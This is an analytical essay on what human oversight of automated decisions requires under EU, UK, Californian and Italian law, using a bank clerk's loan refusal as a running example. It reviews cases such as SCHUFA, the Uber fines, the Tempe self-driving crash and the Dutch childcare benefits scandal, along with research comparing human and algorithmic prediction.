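The GDPR does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Under the 2018 guidelines, human review should be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority proposed in a 2025 draft that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, as PPC Land reports. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case that several drivers had brought against the ride-hailing company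 Uber. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement in deactivating accounts was much more than symbolic.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

If one company calculates a score and another acts on it, it is not obvious which of them makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It also argued that it had not decided anything, because it only supplied information to lenders. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The applicant sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question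 to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. Calculating the score is profiling, which is a form of automated processing.
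3. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.
4. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask. The bank would not know how the score came about, and the agency would say that it had decided nothing.

The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected. It seriously doubted whether the German provision on scoring could count as a law that authorises such decisions, but left the Wiesbaden court to decide.

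In the loan example, the ruling matters most if the 12% comes from an outside agency. Unless the clerk really influenced the outcome, the agency would need an exception under Article 22 and would have to offer the safeguards itself. Whether the agency has made a "decision" therefore depends on how carefully its customers review their cases, which it may have no way of knowing. The Court did not say how often a lender would have to depart from the score to avoid drawing strongly on it. If the bank calculates the score itself, the legal question is whether the clerk is involved enough that the decision is not solely automated.

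Authorities and courts have continued to apply Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land mentions a September 2025 Austrian decision that found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful, and an August 2026 Berlin judgment against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### The Uber fine

Uber received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions, for suspending drivers. Its software monitored how they drove and how customers rated them, and suspended a driver's account if it detected signs of possible fraud. Sterling's 2026 Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of these signs: unnecessary detours that raised the fare, and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete them. The Dutch authority found that low ratings also led to automatic suspension,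 and that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It filed a collective complaint with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. It had already fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and 290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

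The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and made public four days later. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and did not tell them enough about this. Uber has since stopped both infringements. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum was 4%. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after a 1.2 billion euro fine against Meta.

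Uber disputes the decision, according to Sterling. The company says that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge a suspension. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud are usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivation for low ratings. It calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

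Some of these arguments are stronger than others. A chance to challenge a decision afterwards is one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires when an exception already allows automation, so it does not make a suspension a human decision. Whether a brief suspension affects someone significantly depends on the person, but a driver who works through Uber full-time loses all income until it ends, and the authority stressed this loss. The figure of 126 matters more to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the law, and it excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The denial about permanent deactivation raises a factual dispute, because it contradicts the CNIL's description of a "complete absence of human intervention". Records of who approved each deactivation would be the best evidence.

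Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Its appeals against the two earlier fines are also pending. Such challenges are common. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the GDPR. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

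Even if the fine is upheld, it will be of little use in assessing the clerk's involvement. The authority found no human involvement at all, so it did not have to decide how much would have been enough.

### The AI Act: abilities instead of approval

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. High-risk systems include most AI systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product or specify what the deployer has to do.

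Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. Fitted to the bank, the list looks like this:

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results | Knowing that forecasts are weak for recent arrivals in the country, and noticing when refusals suddenly double |
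| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training on the tendency to agree with the screen, perhaps with examples of wrong forecasts |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that 12% is a forecast about similar applicants, and that the 10% limit is the bank's own choice |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button to approve the loan anyway, and permission to press it |
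| (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | A way to halt all refusals and send the files to staff |

An overseer needs abilities (a) to (c) to know that something is wrong, and (d) and (e) to act on it. The list is more specific than anything in the GDPR, and it takes into account that people tend to defer to machines. But it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it describes what the overseer can do without requiring anyone to look at our applicant's file before the refusal goes out.

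The AI Act requires human confirmation in one case. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The drafters evidently chose not to require human confirmation for credit decisions.

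Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

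These provisions do not specify a job title, and Article 26(3) leaves the bank free to organise its own staff. The bank could appoint the credit-risk manager, a small team or the clerk, but it could properly appoint the clerk only if the clerk had authority to depart from the limit.

The duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new dates are:

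- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which Annex I lists

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that buys its model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the provider having to meet Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the bank's refusals.

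### The United Kingdom, California and Italy

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The EU's regulators had to infer this test from the older text, which doesn't state it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful under Article 22A must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

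But failing that test has milder consequences, because the UK no longer prohibits solely automated decisions by default for most personal data. Article 22B restricts those that use sensitive data or rely on a newer legal ground called "recognised legitimate interests". Otherwise an organisation may automate significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In effect, the UK has moved from "a human must decide" towards "a human must be able to intervene". Article 22D also allows a minister to specify by regulation whether particular cases count as meaningful human involvement, so the definition could change without a new Act of Parliament.

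In a September 2026 report, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised reliance on a nominal human, saying that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make their involvement meaningful. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This is a demanding standard. The clerk sees the 12% before anything else in the file, and might have to form a view before seeing it. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the report and adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but wrote in a personal capacity.

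California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) is narrower in scope and stricter about what the human must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *No Robo Bosses Act*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), describes the law's contents based on law firms' analyses. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

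A company that merely allows managers to override its software would not satisfy SB 947. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon told US labour officials that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles considers such an override close to what SB 947 now requires, but an override lets the dismissal go ahead if the supervisor does nothing, while SB 947 prevents it until the reviewer has found supporting evidence.

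The law has other weaknesses. Workers learn about the system only after it has been used against them, whereas an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have required notice beforehand. Penalties are capped at $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue. An employer could also claim that it had no duty to corroborate because the system was just one factor among several and so was not "primarily" relied on.

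Italy's Law 132 of 2025 comes closest to the claim that a human must stay responsible. Under Article 14, public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions. The person who decides keeps their autonomy and decision-making power, and "remains solely responsible" for the outcome. The administration must also let people learn how the system works and trace how officials used it. Article 15 goes further for courts, reserving to the judge every decision on how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule.

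Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had already held in 2019 that an automated administrative decision needs a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting it. Law 132 is clearer about who is responsible for a decision than about what that person must do before making it. It requires administrations to train their staff, but sets no minimum for the time or information an official must have. An official who is solely responsible for a recommendation they cannot check has legal responsibility without control, a situation Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about.

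### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The three conditions would stay the same. The Commission also wanted to clarify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

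The new structure may change little, because the Court of Justice already reads the existing right as a prohibition with exceptions. A text that permits automation "only where" one of the exceptions applies would have much the same effect. The clarification about necessity would change more. At present, someone who objects to an automated refusal can argue that automation was not necessary because the bank's clerks could have decided the case. The Commission's text would remove that argument. PPC Land thinks the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this text. That is probably true for necessity, but Uber would still have needed to meet one of the conditions, offer the safeguards and inform its drivers.

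EU governments have resisted part of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a March analysis by a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and keeps human intervention among the safeguards. But its Recital 38 keeps the Commission's point that an automated decision may be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. The recital adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one, but it does not compare those methods with a decision made by a human.

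The member states' ambassadors were due to approve that draft, but the item disappeared from their agenda and passed to the Irish presidency, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported. The governments agreed on a position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Its wording on Article 22 may differ from the June draft. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament also has a position. Work in the Parliament paused after a dispute within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Until the two institutions agree, the original Article 22 remains the law.

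### The clerk's click under each law

Suppose the clerk sees the 12%, the 10% limit and a "confirm" button, has about thirty seconds per file, and is not allowed to approve anyone above the limit.

| Law | What counts as enough | The clerk who confirms the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Under the regulators' guidelines, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all relevant data | Does not count, so the refusal is solely automated and the bank needs an exception |
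| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained people with authority and support can understand, override and stop the system | Cannot serve as the overseer, but the bank may appoint somebody else |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | "Meaningful human involvement", taking account of how much the decision relies on profiling | Very probably does not count, but the bank may still refuse automatically if it provides the safeguards |
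| California, SB 947 | A reviewer corroborates the output with other information | The law covers only discipline and dismissal; a similar click in a personnel department would fail |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 14 | A person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible | The law covers only public administrations; an official with no power to depart from the limit would not meet it |

The clerk fails every test that could apply, but the bank's legal position differs greatly between the EU and the UK. In the EU, the bank would have to show that the automated refusal was necessary for the contract, that the applicant had explicitly consented, or that a law allowed it. In the UK, it could dismiss the clerk, tell applicants that software makes the decisions, and employ a few people to handle objections. This might serve applicants better if those people can consider new evidence and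 reverse a refusal.

Now suppose the bank gives the clerk twenty minutes per file, access to the payslips and bank statements, and authority to approve an applicant above the limit with a written reason. The clerk finds that the model missed a recent pay rise and approves our applicant's loan. This clerk's involvement would very likely count under the GDPR and the UK's Article 22A, even when the clerk looks at the evidence and agrees with the refusal. A reviewer who worked this way in a Californian personnel department would also have the kind of independent evidence that SB 947 requires.

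Even if the clerk reviews each file carefully, the bank could still breach the AI Act if nobody has told the clerk that the forecasts are unreliable for recent arrivals, or if nobody at the bank can halt the system when refusals suddenly double. Conversely, a well-trained supervisor with a dashboard and a stop button could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 without ever opening the applicant's file, but the refusal would still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

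All these tests assume that a clerk with enough time, information and authority will notice a wrong forecast and act on it. A court can read the job description and test whether the "approve" button works, but neither check shows whether the clerk thought about the case.

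## The case that a human reviewer gives false assurance

Critics of human oversight think this assumption is usually wrong, and that laws built on it can do harm because everyone becomes less careful once a person is involved. Later critics mostly build on *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that describe how people should oversee systems used by governments. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment of a particular output, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. His argument therefore applies to people like the clerk, and much less to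 the credit-risk manager or a supervisor with a dashboard.

### Green's argument

1. People cannot do what the rules ask of them.
2. Lawmakers and the public believe that they can, so the rules make flawed systems seem acceptable.
3. When such a system causes harm, the blame falls on the person operating it and not on those who chose it.

The first step of Green's argument partly concerns loopholes in bans on solely automated decisions. Such a ban changes nothing in a court or a child-protection office, where a person already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an organisation can escape the ban by adding someone who just approves the output. But Green's main claim is that people are unable to oversee these systems well. He cites studies in which people followed wrong outputs and overrode correct ones, and in which training and explanations did not solve the problem.

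He also gives a more general reason. A government usually adopts a system because it forecasts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging a forecast can be harder than making one, which Lisanne Bainbridge listed among the "ironies of automation" in 1983. This reasoning is weaker when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. A clerk who has just phoned the applicant's employer can tell that the income figure is wrong without being good at forecasting defaults.

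For the second step, Green uses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the score if they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges scores that may not change any. This slightly overstates the conflict, since the finding concerned only Loomis's sentence, and a score could change the outcome in a few close cases without affecting the rest. Green's stronger objection is that the court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, and a judge's discretion improves neither. He argues that if a system is acceptable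 only when officials override it frequently, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

The third step draws on a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from a face recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and commanding officer had since faced discipline. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use. Green finds a similar pattern in Austria, where the public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

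Green thinks excellent reviewers would solve only part of the problem. They could stop police from acting on false facial recognition matches, but people who object to police scanning faces at all would still object, and would find it harder to get their objection considered.

### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green doesn't want governments to remove the reviewers and let the systems run. His alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, makes an agency justify a system in writing before using it for important decisions. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the proper role of the system depends on how far the agency can trust it and how much the decision calls for individual discretion:

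| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | People decide, with help from the system only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy system** | The system decides, wholly or mostly | People decide, with help from the system only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and the system to work together has to test them together. Researchers would first watch members of the public use the system in a laboratory, then do the same with the professionals who will use it. The agency would assume that oversight does not work until the tests show that it does. After launch, it would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the system more often for one racial group than another. Green found no existing policy that required such tests before launch.

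The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Approval follows a published report and a public meeting.

This would make it harder to blame the operator, since the record would show who had chosen the system and on what evidence. But the agency would be writing its own justification, and a laboratory test may not reveal how a tired official handles the three-hundredth file of the day. The proposal covers only governments. A bank has no council to ask, so a financial regulator would have to take that role. Somebody would also have to decide whether lending belongs in the left or the right column, and people who think a lender should consider hardship will disagree with those who see lending as only a forecast of repayment.

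### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over the system, and that this protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators thought there was too much water when there was too little. Managers had also put up with a clogging filter for weeks because they did not want to shut the reactor down.

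In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun replacing them on other planes. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot has malfunctioned under those rules. This goes beyond ordinary scapegoating because the rules had assigned the fault before the plane took off.

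Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident makes the news immediately and the operator could have done something. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the headlines about them, which cannot show how common the pattern is. Her argument concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

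### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US agency that investigates transport accidents reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

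| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards a phone streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements at each switch | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
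| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber could have checked recordings of its drivers to see whether they watched the road, but rarely did.

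The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Within days, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog, 2019). The company put a second person back in its cars and changed the software. It said the changed software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking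 more than four seconds before the impact.

Tempe fits Elish's idea only partly. The driver had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view of the road, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver therefore had much more control over the crash than the clerk has over a refusal. But the investigators also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation, so Uber could have expected it from someone who watches a car drive itself around the same loop for hours. The driver was to blame for not paying attention that evening, but was the only one to face criminal charges, even though Uber had made such inattention more likely and more dangerous on every test drive.

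### What the Dutch officials could not see

The safety driver could have seen the danger by looking up, but officials at the Dutch tax authority had no similar way to see what was wrong with their system. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A model gave applications a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, these officials knew that the model had flagged a family but received no information about why. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who could not see this could not object to it, and might reasonably have assumed that the model had found something suspicious.

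### Newer versions of the criticism

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS warns that human oversight can mislead both the organisation using a system and the people affected by it, since both may assume that somebody will catch any error. It also argues that a system can't be relied on to hand difficult cases to a human. A system may not detect that a case is unusual, and even one that registers high uncertainty will continue unless its designers have built in a way to stop. The model in the loan example would still produce a figure of 12% for an applicant unlike anyone in its records, and the clerk's screen would look the same as usual.

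One of the paper's examples is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. It gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume that the system is deciding by itself and set up oversight accordingly. This presumption would stop organisations from avoiding scrutiny by adding a reviewer.

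Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the law encourages such claims. The GDPR's strictest rules apply only when a decision is solely automated, and a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. They also object to the word "loop". When a person controls a robot remotely, signals travel from its sensors to the person and instructions travel back, which forms a loop. A loan refusal goes to the applicant, and usually nothing comes back. They advise asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. The paper warns about empty claims but does not count how many companies make them.

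Most of this criticism concerns a single reviewer at a screen. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on the reviewer's relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. Professionals learn by asking each other about odd cases, and a precise-looking score may make them feel that they no longer need to. Our clerk might once have asked a colleague about a puzzling file. If nobody does that any more, the bank's staff will slowly get worse at recognising a bad forecast, even if each of them has the authority to reject it. This argument is theoretical, and Banks does not test it on teams of reviewers.

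### The reply that conditions are to blame

Defenders of human review can accept nearly all of these cases. The Dutch officials lacked information, Ofqual's advisers lacked power, and Uber left one person alone with a monotonous task. On this view, oversight failed because organisations did it badly. The EDPS often attributes such failures to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. Crick wants organisations to show that the reviewer can control the system, has authority over the decision and can respond to a challenge. Wilson and colleagues also think that people and machines can combine their strengths if designers consider who sees what, and when.

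Green concedes that better design could help, for instance by making reviewers form a view before they see the system's output. He doubts that this would be enough, because staff would still be checking a system their employer bought for being better than they are. Experiments can test how well reviewers do under good conditions. Without proof, defenders of human review would keep the reviewer and improve the conditions, while Green would not let an agency rely on a reviewer until the agency had shown that the arrangement works.

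Good conditions are also expensive. A clerk who confirms 400 refusals a day at thirty seconds each needs three hours and twenty minutes. At twenty minutes each, the same files would take 133 hours, which would require about 17 clerks working eight-hour days. A bank that bought the model to save on staff has an obvious reason to keep reviews at thirty seconds, and a law that requires only a human reviewer allows this.

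### What a signature should mean in law

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta examines when a reviewer should have to pay for harm under Spanish and French law, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). Under fault-based liability, someone who wrongfully or carelessly causes harm has to compensate the victim. Silva Urdaneta argues that signing a decision does not prove control over it, and sets four conditions for effective control:

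- access to the relevant information
- an understanding of how the system functions
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

The Dutch officials lacked the first condition, and a clerk who may not approve anyone above the limit lacks the last two. The Tempe driver had the power to intervene but did not use it, which matters because Silva Urdaneta also asks whether the person exercised the control they had. Records help to prove whether the four conditions were present, but they are not a condition themselves.

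To win compensation, the applicant would have to show both that the review was poor and that it caused the loss, which is difficult if a careful clerk might have missed the error too. Courts can sometimes compensate a lost chance instead. If proper review would have had a 30% chance of reversing the refusal, the applicant might receive roughly 30% of the loss.

Liability also does not pass automatically to the bank or the software company when the clerk had no control. A court must establish who controlled the conditions that mattered. This is fairer than blaming whoever signed, but it leaves the applicant with more to prove, and contracts may complicate the case further. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that powerful developers can far too freely pass liability to deployers, who are often in a worse position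 to prevent harm. A small lender that buys its model could then, like its own clerk, be blamed for a decision it had little control over.

English public law offers a different approach, which examines what an authority found out before it decided. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) points out that the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK's new rules do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even when an AI recommendation strongly influenced the result. Huq proposes to fill this gap with the duty to inquire, which comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside.

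A newly elected council there had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers.

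Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has a similar duty, which covers the system as well as the individual case. A benefits office that bases refusals on a risk score would need to know whether the score suits that purpose and how reliable it is. The more the office relies on the score, the more it would have to find out. Because the duty rests on the public authority, the office could not shift it onto whoever signed the refusal letter.

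Courts apply this duty leniently, however, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because a system's reliability becomes essential information once an authority depends on it heavily. Even so, an office might well satisfy a court by reading the supplier's own test results, without checking whether its officials notice when the score is wrong.

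## The case for letting a tested system decide

If reviewers often miss a system's errors, an organisation can give them better conditions for review or do without them. Green would let a trustworthy system make decisions that need little discretion. Supporters of automation go further, arguing that compulsory human involvement makes decisions slower, less accurate and less consistent. They think a bank's duty to make good decisions about its applicants comes before any duty to have a human make them. Some legal scholars want the law to require automation where a system clearly outperforms people.

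The delay from human review can be calculated. If the bank has five clerks for careful reviews instead of the 17 it needs, 280 of each day's 400 refusals join a queue, and even applicants with an excellent case must wait. The claims about accuracy and consistency need evidence, which psychologists began to collect long before machine learning.

### Clinicians and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared forecasts that experts made about people, after reading a file and perhaps doing an interview, with forecasts from a formula that combined recorded facts in a fixed way. He reviewed about 20 studies, on questions such as whether students would pass a course or prisoners would break parole. In almost all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

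William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2000, with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and people were in 6% to 16%. The rest were close. Experienced professionals did no better against the formulas than beginners, and clinicians did worse against them when they had interviewed the person.

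Ties were therefore common, and a bank could not infer from these averages that its own model beats its own clerks. But the formula is still preferable in a tie, because it is cheaper and gives the same answer to the same file every time, which people often don't. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price identical cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

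### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could do better than judges at deciding whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Bail suited the question because the decision depends on predicting what the defendant will do if released. The researchers took about 758,000 New York City cases from between 2008 and 2013, trained the algorithm on some and tested it on others.

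In a simulation that jailed as many people as the judges had, the algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, they could cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. The study also found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

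Such a comparison is difficult because a defendant in jail cannot skip a court date, so nobody knows whether that person would have skipped it if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The outcome is known only for the people an earlier decision-maker selected. A bank has the same problem with the loan applicants it refuses.

The missing outcomes could make the algorithm look better than it is. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one tells the judge that he has no intention of coming back. The judge jails him and releases the other, who appears in court. An algorithm trained only on the released defendant will predict that people with this record will appear, and would release both.

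Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers could start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm pick ten more to jail. The lenient judge released all of the remaining 80, so their outcomes are on record. If eight of them failed to appear, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge did.

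This method can only make a lenient judge stricter. The headline figures also include people whom judges jailed but the algorithm would release, and the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from similar defendants who went free. They checked how much the results depended on the two groups being alike, but the figures still come from a simulation, and no court ran its bail hearings this way. A bank could get better evidence by lending to a random sample of applicants above its limit. At a forecast of 12%, where the average loan loses 200 euros, a hundred such loans would cost about 20,000 euros.

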